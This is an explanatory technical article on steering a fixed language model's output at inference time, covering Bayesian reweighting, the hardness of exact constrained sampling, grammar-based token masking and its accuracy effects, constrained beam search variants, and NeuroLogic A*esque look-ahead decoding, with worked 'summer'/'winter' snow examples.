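# Look-ahead search and trained guide models for controlling a language model without retraining it

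## Making a fixed model's output meet a condition

Controlled text generation means making a language model's output meet a requirement, such as containing certain words, following a format or keeping a polite tone. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by when they are applied. Some are applied in training, where engineers retrain or fine-tune the model to make the wanted behaviour more likely. Others are applied at inference, when the finished model writes, and can leave its weights (the billions of numbers set in training) unchanged. In this second case, the model is called the base model, and the method changes the rule for choosing its tokens.

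### From probabilities to text

A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. At every step the base model takes the text so far and computes one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole:

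$$p(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, the user's prompt included.

A decoding rule must still choose which token to write. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that this choice takes two separate operations, reshaping the distribution and drawing from it, and that most accounts skip over the draw. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so it returns the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after some unlikely tokens have been removed. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Sampling produces more varied text, though *Foundations of Large Language Models*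 (2025) warns of degenerate text when k or p is too large.

Greedy decoding can also miss more probable text. Suppose the model gives token A probability 0.5 and token B probability 0.4, and the most likely next token has probability 0.4 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends up with a pair of probability 0.20, when starting with B would have given 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping k partial outputs instead of one. At each step it extends them all with likely next tokens, scores each extension by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and keeps the k best. With k = 2, it keeps both A and B after the first step, so it finds the more probable pair.

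Every extra token adds a negative number to that sum, so long texts score worse than short ones. The usual fix is to divide the score by the length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1.0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates beam search as good for translation and summarisation, where there is close to a single correct output, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems have largely abandoned it. Beam search remains common in constrained generation because keeping several drafts in parallel gives more chances of finding one that meets the constraint. However, plain beam search ranks drafts only by their probability under the base model, so the ranking doesn't account for whether a draft meets any requirement.

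If the weights stay fixed, one copy of the model can serve every requirement, and the requirement can change from one request to the next. Fine-tuning also falls short when a requirement is strict. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) observes that a softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a model fine-tuned to avoid a word keeps some chance of writing it. Putting the requirement in the prompt also leaves the weights unchanged and is the obvious thing to try first, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will meet the requirement.

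### The target and its factorisation

A constraint is a yes-or-no condition on the whole output, such as "contains the word snow". Always meeting it is trivial if nothing else matters, because a program could print the same snowy sentence for every request. The outputs should also stay as close as possible to what the base model would have written anyway. Kim and colleagues make this precise. Write $\alpha$ for the constraint, take the base model's distribution over complete outputs, set every output that fails $\alpha$ to zero, and scale up the rest:

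$$p(x \mid \alpha) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ meets } \alpha]}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the probability that an unguided output meets the constraint $\alpha$. Among all distributions that never violate $\alpha$, the base model conditioned on $\alpha$ is the closest to the original base model in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It keeps the odds between any two valid outputs the same as in the base model.

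Rejection sampling draws exactly from this target by generating full texts until one meets the condition. It takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, which is fine when $Z$ is a quarter but impractical when it is one in a billion. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an extreme case in which the model writes $D$ random bits and the only acceptable output is all zeros. Rejection sampling then needs $2^D D$ model calls in expectation, which is over 30 billion at $D = 30$. If a perfect test could check after each bit whether the string can still succeed, 60 calls would be enough.

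So there is a lot to gain from judging tokens as they come, and that requires the target's own next-token probabilities. Bayes' rule supplies them:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; p(\alpha \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{p(\alpha \mid x_{<t})}$$

The base model already outputs the first factor in the numerator. The second is the future-satisfaction probability, which is the chance that the base model will meet the constraint if it continues from the partial output plus the candidate token. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so one can ignore it, multiply the two factors for each token and rescale the products to sum to one. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Parser Already Knows* that the ideal correction multiplies each token's output probability by one factor and leaves the model's internal computation unchanged.

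Take a story in which the next word is either "summer" or "winter", and the output must contain "snow" somewhere later on.

| Next word | Base model's probability | Chance that "snow" follows later | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| winter | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

The products sum to 0.23, so the probability of choosing "winter" under the constraint is 0.2/0.23, or about 0.87. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 unguided stories, 600 continue with "summer" and 30 of those mention snow, while 400 continue with "winter" and 200 of those mention snow. So 200 of the 230 stories that mention snow are winter stories.

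Greedy decoding would have picked "summer", and a random continuation from there contains no snow 19 times in 20. The target distribution still allows "summer", and about 13% of constrained stories use it. In those stories, the same reweighting at every later token favours the kinds of snow that the model makes likely in a summer story, perhaps on a glacier or in a memory.

### Why nobody can compute the future term exactly

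The example simply stipulates the 0.05 and the 0.5. For a real model, the definition calls for a sum over every possible continuation that meets the constraint:

$$p(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}\,:\; x \text{ meets } \alpha} p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about $10^{94}$ possible continuations. Computing even the probability that a text of length $T$ ends in the word "love" requires summing over a number of sequences that grows exponentially with $T$, as *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes.

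A sum with very many terms can still be easy to compute. In a Markov model, the next token depends only on a bounded summary of the past, so dynamic programming can merge all partial outputs that share a summary and compute the sum efficiently. A neural language model conditions on the entire text so far, so any two partial outputs may have different continuation probabilities. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that this makes the sum intractable in general, even for a constraint as simple as "the text ends at exactly length L".

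They prove this by taking a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables and building a model that writes $m$ random bits, which encode one assignment of the variables. The model then stops if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, but the probability that the text ends right after the $m$ bits equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^m$. Computing this probability exactly would therefore also give the number of satisfying assignments, and counting those is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

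The same construction shows that finding the most probable complete text is NP-hard, since a satisfying assignment yields one text of probability $2^{-m}$ and a failing one yields two texts with half that probability each. Beam search is thus a heuristic for a problem that is hard even without a constraint. Some constraints are still easy to meet, such as fixed opening words, where one starts the model from those words.

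Training does not solve this problem in general. Assuming P ≠ NP, Kim and colleagues show that for some base models and some easily checked constraints, no efficient token-by-token model reproduces the target exactly. Finding any single valid output, regardless of its probability, can still be hard. Botta and colleagues construct a model that generates $D$ bits, with the last bit making their sum odd unless the first $D-1$ bits match a hidden string. If the constraint requires an even sum, an algorithm has to find the hidden string by guessing, which takes on the order of $2^{D-1}$ model calls.

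A perfect test of whether a partial output can still succeed removes this second difficulty, but sampling with it does not produce the target distribution. Suppose the model writes random bits and the output must contain at least one zero. The test rules out nothing until the last position, where it forces a zero if all the earlier bits are ones. The string of ones ending in a zero therefore appears twice as often as any other valid string. Sampling from the target distribution requires knowing how likely each partial output is to succeed, not just whether it can.

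These results rule out an exact method that works for every model, so practical methods approximate. But they are all worst-case results, and several use models built to make the problem hard. They do not show that the chance of an output containing the word "snow" is hard to estimate for any particular trained model, and a rough estimate may be enough.

### Two ways to estimate it

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a trade-off between accuracy and computation. One family of methods, look-ahead search, has the base model generate some tokens beyond each candidate to see where that candidate leads. This needs no training and works with any constraint that a program can check, but the extra computation is repeated for every output. In the story example, there is a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or about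 0.36, that none of 20 sampled continuations after "summer" would contain snow, and the estimate would then be zero instead of 0.05. Sampling more continuations makes the estimate more accurate, but they must be generated for every candidate at every position.

In the other family of methods, engineers train a guide in advance. The guide is a separate, usually smaller model that estimates from the partial output how likely the finished output is to meet the condition, and its estimates are used to reweight the base model's choices. Looking ahead then requires only running the guide, but the guide's errors directly affect which token is chosen.

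Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) object to both search and trained guides in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. They argue that search scales badly because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, and that the usual guides need carefully assembled training data for each new family of constraints and still don't guarantee that the output will meet them. These objections are fair but limited, and they come from researchers proposing an alternative. Their method trains a surrogate model to imitate the base model. The surrogate is simple enough that the sum over its possible continuations can be computed exactly. It is still a trained predictor, but its training does not depend on the constraint.

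### Hard constraints, soft attributes and rewards

A keyword check returns yes or no, while a sentiment classifier returns a score such as 0.7. Liang and colleagues call control over the wording and form of a text hard control, and control over qualities such as sentiment, style or safety soft control. The same mathematics covers both if the yes-or-no indicator is replaced with a non-negative weight $\tau(x)$ on each complete output, larger for better ones. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes this in Bayesian terms, with the base model as the prior, the weight as the likelihood that the text has the attribute, and the target as the posterior.

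Rewards fit the same mould. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, set $\tau(x) = \exp(r(x)/\beta)$ for a reward $r$. The resulting target maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, so a small $\beta$ lets the reward pull hard and a large one keeps the output close to what the model would have written. The future term becomes the average of $\tau$ over the base model's continuations, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a value function. The next-token rule keeps its shape:

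$$p^{*}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\tau(x) \mid x_{\le t}\right]$$

If $\tau$ only takes the values 0 and 1, the average is the future-satisfaction probability again. An exponentiated reward is never zero, so it doesn't strictly rule out any token or output, which limits what a method can guarantee. The result can also only be as good as the classifier or reward function that produces the score, whereas a condition such as containing the word "snow" can be checked without dispute.

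### CommonGen, coverage and success rate

Many of the earlier methods for hard constraints report results on CommonGen (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for everyday common sense. The task is to write one sentence that describes an ordinary scene and uses every concept in an unordered set of three to five, each a common noun or verb. For "dog, frisbee, catch, throw", "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it" qualifies, since inflected forms count. The dataset pairs 35,141 concept sets with about 79,000 sentences. Its 1,497 test sets contain only four or five concepts each, and no pair of concepts from a test set occurs together in the training data.

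Coverage is the average share of the required concepts that appear in an output. In the original CommonGen experiments, a fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 79.1% and the best model, BART, reached 97.4%, compared with 99.3% for human writers. Coverage doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense, so "a dog throws a frisbee" gets credit for every concept it mentions. CommonGen results therefore include separate quality scores, most of which compare the output with sentences that people wrote.

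Success rate is a stricter measure than coverage because it counts only outputs that contain every required concept. If half of a system's sentences use all four of their concepts and the other half drop one, coverage is 87.5% and the success rate is 50%. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) reports that NADO, a trained guide, reached 97.1% coverage and an 88.8% success rate with a fine-tuned GPT-2-large on the development set. That gap is about what independent misses would produce, since 0.971 to the fourth power is 0.89. With ten required concepts, the same coverage and independent misses would give a success rate of roughly 75%.

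## Masking tokens and tracking constraints in beam search

Masking takes the least computation of any way to control a fixed model, and it does not estimate how the text will continue. Before the model generates each token, a program finds the tokens that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Most software that offers guaranteed valid JSON (a text format for passing data between programs) relies on masking.

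### Masking with automata and grammars

Suppose the output must look like `{"x": 12}`, with any whole number in place of 12. A finite automaton for this format has one state per stage of the object. The first state allows only an opening brace. The field name and colon come next, then a digit, and then either another digit or the closing brace, which leads to the accepting state. The masking program tracks the current state and allows only tokens that have a transition out of it.

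A finite automaton has no memory beyond its state, so it can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. For general JSON or a programming language, the program instead uses a grammar and a parser that remembers which brackets are still open. The masking step stays the same. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) names the open-source libraries Outlines and XGrammar and OpenAI's API as systems that mask this way.

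Masking leaves the probabilities of "summer" and "winter" at 0.6 and 0.4, when the target is 0.13 and 0.87. The mask allows both words because a story that opens with either can still mention snow. A mask for "contains the word snow" blocks only the token that ends the text, and only until "snow" has appeared.

Such a mask also doesn't ensure that the text finishes within the token limit. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening new braces in a JSON object. Each brace is legal because enough closing braces could still follow, but the output is invalid if the model reaches the token limit first. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested masking on maths problems in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* and found that between 90.8% and 98.0% of the outputs were valid, depending on the model. Running out of tokens is the most likely explanation for the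 invalid outputs, since the mask rules out nearly every other formatting error.

Dang and colleagues fix this by working backwards from the limit. Their program marks the accepting states at the last position. At each earlier position, it marks every state with a transition into a state marked for the next one. The mask then allows a token only if it leads to a state marked for that position. This guarantees a valid output within the limit for any constraint an automaton can express. But the mask still doesn't account for how likely success is, so a story that reaches its last token without mentioning snow gets "snow" as its last word.

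### How far masking moves the distribution

Let $a$ be the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens at some step. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by $a$, so the new distribution is $q(x) = p(x)/a$ on those tokens and zero elsewhere. Its KL divergence from the base model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{x \text{ allowed}} q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_{x \text{ allowed}} q(x) \log \frac{1}{a} = \log \frac{1}{a}$$

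If a model is about to answer in prose and gives the opening brace a probability of 0.02, the mask raises that to 1, and the distortion is log 50, or about 3.9 with natural logarithms. If the model had given the brace a probability of 0.9, the distortion would be only about 0.1. Reddy and colleagues show that the divergence of the whole masked output from the base model is the expected sum of these distortions, log(1/a), over all steps, where a is the total probability the base model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. They call this divergence a projection tax.

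A large sum is not in itself a fault, because any method that always meets the constraint has to move at least $\log(1/Z)$ away from the base model, where $Z$ is again the chance that an unguided output is valid. For example, if every valid output starts with a brace, then so does every output of the ideal target distribution, and the brace contributes the same 3.9 there. Problems arise when $a$ differs from one route to another.

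Suppose the model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and its next token is valid with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Valid outputs starting with A have probability 0.05 and those starting with B have 0.45, so the target starts with A 10% of the time. A mask leaves both first tokens at 50% and then forces a valid second token, so outputs starting with A appear five times too often. The total divergence is 1.20, although the constraint requires only 0.69.

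Grammar-aligned decoding methods aim at the undistorted target when the constraint is a grammar. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) lists three ways to approximate that target. Adaptive sampling uses earlier samples to correct later ones. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises a complete output and accepts or rejects each revision at random, with odds that favour probable texts. Sequential Monte Carlo grows a set of particles, often with masking to propose their next tokens, and reweights them along the way.

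### Whether masking makes answers worse

Researchers disagree about how much this distortion matters in practice. Reddy and colleagues blame the mask for lost accuracy. They tested six models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, using a plain prompt, a prompt that describes the required JSON, and the same JSON prompt with masking. Describing the format lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. The 7-billion-parameter model got 71.4% right with the plain prompt, 71.2% with the JSON prompt and 43.6% with the mask.

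Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison and attribute the drop in scores to the prompt. They tested six open-weight models on three reasoning benchmarks with four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was present without masking.

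Part of the difference comes from the choice of task. On the same 500 maths problems with JSON output, Lee and colleagues' figures average to a loss of 6.6 points from the prompt and another 4.3 from the mask. That is more than their overall average, but still well below what Reddy and colleagues found with older models. Scoring may explain a little more. Reddy and colleagues' masked scores are identical to their scores on a stricter test that also requires valid JSON, so malformed outputs may have counted as wrong only in the masked condition. There were too few malformed outputs for this to account for most of a 28-point drop.

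Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that masking should, if anything, help. If the model's reasoning is held fixed and the format permits the correct answer, each masked step divides the probability of that answer's next token by some $a \le 1$, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. This argument is sound but covers only the final answer, and they accept that masking the reasoning as well can help or hurt.

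In their experiments, ten open models ran on the same prompts with and without a mask, and masking never lowered the score. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because they counted every output that didn't parse as wrong, even correct JSON inside a Markdown code block. Gemma2-9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on the school maths benchmark GSM8K, mainly because only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs had parsed. Where a model already followed the format, most of the gain came from restricting which answers were allowed. In a task that asks for the last letters of four names, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely before a short JSON answer. Masking for the format alone left that score unchanged, but also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%.

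Masking clearly helps when software has to parse the output, and the broader tests suggest that it slightly worsens reasoning on average. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also cites a causal analysis that found output format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. But the large losses that Reddy and colleagues report remain unexplained, and individual systems can still fail badly. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with JSON masking than in free text, but GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on maths when the API forced it to write XML.

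Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely before any mask applies. In Reddy and colleagues' version, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the structured output under a mask with the draft in its context. Because the draft already contains an answer, formatting that answer is a likely continuation, so the model gives the allowed tokens more probability. For the smallest model, the average $a$ on the MATH problems rose from 0.46 to 0.82, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. Average accuracy over six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

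The second pass still loses a lot of accuracy. On the MATH problems, 76.0% of the largest model's drafts were right but only 58.6% of its final outputs were, compared with 47.6% for masking alone. Reddy and colleagues traced this loss in four models and found that 16% to 27% of correct drafts became wrong final outputs. Some of the benefit comes from having more tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 23 points on the MATH problems, but only 3 when both methods had the same total token budget.

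Lee and colleagues likewise recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and reformat in a second turn. Nguyen and colleagues use a single pass, in which the model reasons without a mask until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that normally ends its text, and the mask applies only after that. Their method added fewer than 15 tokens per output.

### Beams that track required words

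Drafting works well for formats because almost any answer can be written as JSON. Including a required word is harder because the preceding text has to make the word fit. Plain beam search doesn't account for this requirement, so it drops improbable texts early even if they would meet it. The methods below retain such texts by reserving places in the beam for partial outputs that have made progress toward meeting the requirement.

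*Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) introduced constrained beam search. Suppose a caption must contain "chair" or "chairs", and also "desk" or "table". An automaton tracks these requirements with four states: neither met, only the chair, only the desk, and both. The algorithm keeps a separate beam for each state. At every step it extends every partial caption with every word in the vocabulary and places each longer caption in the beam for the requirements it now meets. Each beam then keeps only its most probable captions. The search ends when the beam for "both" holds a finished caption more probable than any unfinished one.

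When a rare word lowers a caption's probability, that caption competes only with captions that have met the same requirements. Accepting either "chair" or "chairs" for one requirement adds no beams, but each further requirement doubles the number of beams.

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, avoid the doubling by grouping partial outputs by how many constraint tokens they contain, whichever ones those are. The beams form a grid, with the position in the text along one side and the number of constraint tokens along the other. Each partial output also carries a record of the constraints it has covered and of whether it is in the middle of a required phrase. It can grow in three ways:

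- It can generate a free token from the model and stay in its row.
- It can start a new constraint, which means appending the first token of a required word or phrase, however improbable, and moving up a row.
- If it is in the middle of a phrase, it must continue with the phrase's next token, which also moves it up a row.

The result is the most probable finished text in the top row, where every constraint token is present.

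The number of beams in the grid still depends on the request, which is awkward on graphics processors because they work best with fixed sizes. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) introduces dynamic beam allocation, which keeps one beam of fixed size and divides its slots among groups called banks. Each bank holds partial outputs that contain the same number of constraint tokens. The candidates at each step are the best extensions overall, every partial output extended by each constraint token it still lacks, and every partial output extended by its most probable token. Each bank gets an equal share of the slots, and if a bank has too few candidates, its spare slots go to neighbouring banks. If a partial output breaks off a constraint phrase halfway, the algorithm no longer counts that phrase's tokens as met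 constraints. An output can end only after it has met all its constraints.

Grouping by the number of constraints met can discard the best output early, a problem Papay and Klinger (2026) examine in detail in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*. Suppose a text must contain four words, a, b, c and d, listed from most common to rarest, and the most probable order overall is d, c, b, a. In grid beam search with three places per beam, the four possible first words compete for the same three places. The rarest, d, is dropped, so the best order is lost after one step. Constrained beam search would have kept that order, because it has a separate beam for texts that so far contain only d of the four words.

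Papay and Klinger measured this by having Llama-3.1 8B write sentences for CommonGen's concept sets without seeing the concepts in its prompt. Under grid beam search, the correlation between how common a concept was and how late it appeared was −0.28, so common words tended to come first. Their correction lowers each partial output's log-probability by an estimate of how much adding the missing words will reduce it, based on how probable those words are on average. This brought the correlation to −0.06, and the sentences were more probable under the model.

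### NeuroLogic decoding

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) accepts a wider range of constraints within a single beam. The user writes the constraint as clauses joined by "and", where each clause is one phrase condition or several joined by "or". A recipe might require ("beef" or "steak") and "butter" and not "beans". Any combination of required and forbidden phrases fits this form.

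During the search, each clause is in one of four states. It may be unmet but still possible to meet, like the beef clause before either word appears. It may have failed permanently, like the last clause once "beans" appears. It may be met for now, like the last clause before "beans" appears. Or it may be met permanently, because a required phrase has appeared and later text can't remove it.

At each step, the algorithm extends all $k$ partial outputs with every token in the vocabulary and reduces the candidates to $k$ again:

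1. **Pruning.** It discards every candidate with a clause that has failed for good. From the rest, it keeps those that rank high both in probability and in the number of clauses met.
2. **Grouping.** It groups the candidates by which clauses they have met for good. As in constrained beam search, a text with only the butter is in a different group from a text with only the beef.
3. **Selecting.** It scores the candidates in each group and takes the best from each group in turn until the beam is full, starting with the group that has the highest score.

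The score is the candidate's likelihood plus a bonus for partly completed phrases:

$$\text{score} = P + \lambda \cdot \max_i \frac{\text{tokens of phrase } i \text{ already matched}}{\text{tokens in phrase } i}$$

The maximum runs over required phrases in unmet clauses. If the text must contain "apple tree" and a candidate ends in "The boy climbs an apple", the candidate has matched half of the phrase, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ its bonus is 0.05. This bonus keeps a candidate in the beam when the first word of a phrase is improbable but the remaining words are likely to follow it.

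Choosing texts from each group in turn keeps those with the easy words from filling the beam, and it doesn't require a separate beam for every combination. The beam has only $k$ places, so some groups may get none. The algorithm returns the best text among those that meet the most clauses, but that text may not meet all of them. On CommonGen with a fine-tuned GPT-2, all three single-beam and grid methods covered about 97% of the concepts, but only NeuroLogic's sentences scored better than those of plain beam search on the quality measures.

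### An example where every method commits too early

We return to the story that must contain "snow", now with a beam of two. The first word is "summer" (probability 0.6) or "winter" (0.4), and the second is "morning" or "evening" (0.5 each). To keep the example short, "snow" can appear only as the third word, with probability 0.05 if the first word is "summer" and 0.5 if it is "winter".

| Opening | Probability so far | Probability with "snow" added |
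|---|---|---|
| summer morning | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| summer evening | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| winter morning | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| winter evening | 0.20 | 0.10 |

None of the four openings contains "snow", so they share an automaton state in constrained beam search, a row in the grid, a bank in dynamic beam allocation and a group in NeuroLogic. Each method ranks them by their probability so far, so it keeps the summer openings and drops the winter ones. The best story it can then find has a probability of 0.015, although one with a probability of 0.10 was available. NeuroLogic's bonus doesn't change the order of the openings, because "snow" is a single token that none of them has begun, so the bonus is zero for all four. A mask doesn't change the order either, because it allows all four.

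A beam of four would keep the winter openings here. In a longer story, though, each added word multiplies the variants of "summer", and they soon fill a wider beam too. Papay and Klinger's correction doesn't help, because all four openings lack the same word, so the correction subtracts the same amount from each.

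## Searching ahead with the model's own continuations

The summer and winter example comes from *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021), where it shows why a search needs to look ahead. The algorithm keeps NeuroLogic's clauses, pruning and grouping, and changes only the score. It runs the base model a few tokens past each candidate, then scores candidates higher if a missing phrase becomes likely after them.

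### Scoring the past and the future together

The idea comes from A\* (pronounced "A star"), a search algorithm from 1968 that is often used to find routes. A\* ranks each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, such as the straight line to the destination. Without that estimate, the search would keep favouring routes that had barely started, because they are the shortest. For text, the algorithm adds the log-probability of the partial output to an estimate of how well the rest can score. Beam search is the special case in which that estimate is always zero.

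The ideal estimate would come from the best of all possible continuations. Lu and colleagues approximate it with a look-ahead of $\ell$ tokens, and their full score for a candidate ending at position $t$ is

$$f(x_{\le t}) = \log p(x_{\le t}) + \lambda_1 \max_a \frac{|\hat{a}|}{|a|} + \lambda_2 \max_a \; \max_{t \le t' \le t+\ell} \log p(a \text{ starts at } t' \mid x_{<t'})$$

Here $a$ runs over the required phrases that are still missing. The middle term is NeuroLogic's old bonus for partly completed phrases, where $\hat{a}$ is the part of the phrase already written. The last term is new. At each position in the look-ahead text, the program takes the probability the base model gives to each missing phrase coming next. It keeps only the highest of these values, and $\lambda_2$ sets its weight.

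This works even if the look-ahead text doesn't contain "snow". If the most likely continuation is "summer morning light", the program can still read off the 0.05 probability of "snow" at the position of "light".

We now redo the step where the earlier methods went wrong, with the same four openings and a beam of two. One token of look-ahead is enough here, and we set $\lambda_2$ to 1. The middle term is zero for all four openings.

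| Opening | Log-probability so far | Log-probability of "snow" next | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| summer morning | −1.20 | −3.00 | −4.20 |
| summer evening | −1.20 | −3.00 | −4.20 |
| winter morning | −1.61 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| winter evening | −1.61 | −0.69 | −2.30 |

The beam keeps both winter openings, and the next step finds the story with probability 0.10 that the other methods missed. In this example, the winter openings rank above the summer ones only when $\lambda_2$ exceeds about 0.18, so with $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ the beam would still have kept the summer openings.

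The last term roughly approximates the future-satisfaction probability. It uses only the position with the highest probability, while the correct calculation would combine the chances over all positions. Suppose "snow" has probability 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 at three successive positions, whichever words come before it. The chance that it appears somewhere is then about 0.32, but the heuristic uses 0.20. The heuristic also takes the maximum over the missing phrases, so if both "snow" and "camel" are missing, a candidate that makes "snow" likely is not penalized for making "camel" nearly impossible. The algorithm also still searches for one high-scoring text, so it returns a winter story every time instead of sampling from the target distribution.

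### Four kinds of look-ahead, and why the name ends in "esque"

Lu and colleagues tried four ways to produce the continuation:

- Greedy look-ahead always takes the most probable next token, which gives one continuation per candidate.
- Soft look-ahead also follows one path, but at each step it feeds the model a weighted average of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) instead of a single token. A temperature controls the weights. Near zero this is the same as greedy look-ahead, and at very high temperatures every token counts equally.
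- Beam look-ahead runs a small beam search from each candidate and returns several likely continuations.
- Sampled look-ahead draws several continuations at random from the model.

When a candidate has several continuations, it gets the score of the best one. Each continuation requires extra runs of the base model, and the paper gives this extra computation as the reason for testing only the greedy version with off-the-shelf GPT-2 on CommonGen.

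True A\* guarantees the best path if its estimate is admissible, meaning that it never makes the rest of the route look worse than the best available route. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road is shorter, but a look-ahead of a few tokens is not. Suppose the greedy continuation of "winter" moves indoors, where "snow" has probability 0.01, and a slightly less likely continuation stays outdoors, where "snow" has probability 0.5. Greedy look-ahead then underestimates the best chance of reaching "snow" from "winter" by a factor of fifty. A\* also keeps the partial routes it has set aside and can return to them, whereas beam search discards them permanently.

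The algorithm doesn't guarantee the best text. Lu and colleagues put "esque" in its name to signal that it borrows A\*'s estimate but keeps beam search's pruning. Pachet and Roy show that exact search is NP-hard even when the constraint is only a list of allowed tokens for each position.

The same score works without a constraint if the estimate is the log-probability of the look-ahead text itself. The search then favours tokens that lead to fluent text. On short stories by a fine-tuned GPT-2, adding this look-ahead to beam search raised human raters' overall score from 2.32 to 2.63 out of 3. *AdaDec* (2025) applies a similar idea to code. It extends each of the leading candidate tokens greedily by a fixed number of tokens, then re-ranks the candidates by the model's confidence in each token and its extension.

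### What look-ahead added on GPT-2

These results are from 2021, and all except those of a translation test come from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards and can't follow instructions.

With a fine-tuned GPT-2 on CommonGen's validation set, lengthening the greedy look-ahead improved the output up to a horizon of about 5 to 7 tokens, then made it worse. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of approximating the distant future. That seems right, since the text the search eventually writes will soon diverge from a single greedy continuation. A longer window also gives every candidate more positions where a high value could occur, so it probably separates good candidates from bad ones less well. Beam look-ahead improved up to a width of about 11, and sampled look-ahead stopped improving after a certain number of samples. Soft look-ahead was slightly better than greedy,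 but only with a carefully chosen temperature.

On the CommonGen test set, the choice among greedy, beam and sampled look-ahead made little difference. Compared with plain NeuroLogic, look-ahead made the sentences read better but barely changed coverage (97.7% to 97.8% with greedy look-ahead). For "cut, piece, use, wood", plain NeuroLogic produced "Piece of wood used for cutting", while the version with look-ahead produced "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw."

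The gain in constraint satisfaction was much larger in question generation, where off-the-shelf GPT-2 had to write a question containing given keywords. The question had to start with a question word and have an auxiliary verb or a form of "to be" in second or third place. For "Nevada, desert, border", an acceptable output is "What is the name of the desert near the border of Nevada?" Look-ahead raised keyword coverage from 90.6% to 100% and the human raters' overall score from 2.51 to 2.76. The search had more to correct in this task because GPT-2 had not been trained for it, and its own probabilities did little to steer it toward a question containing the keywords.

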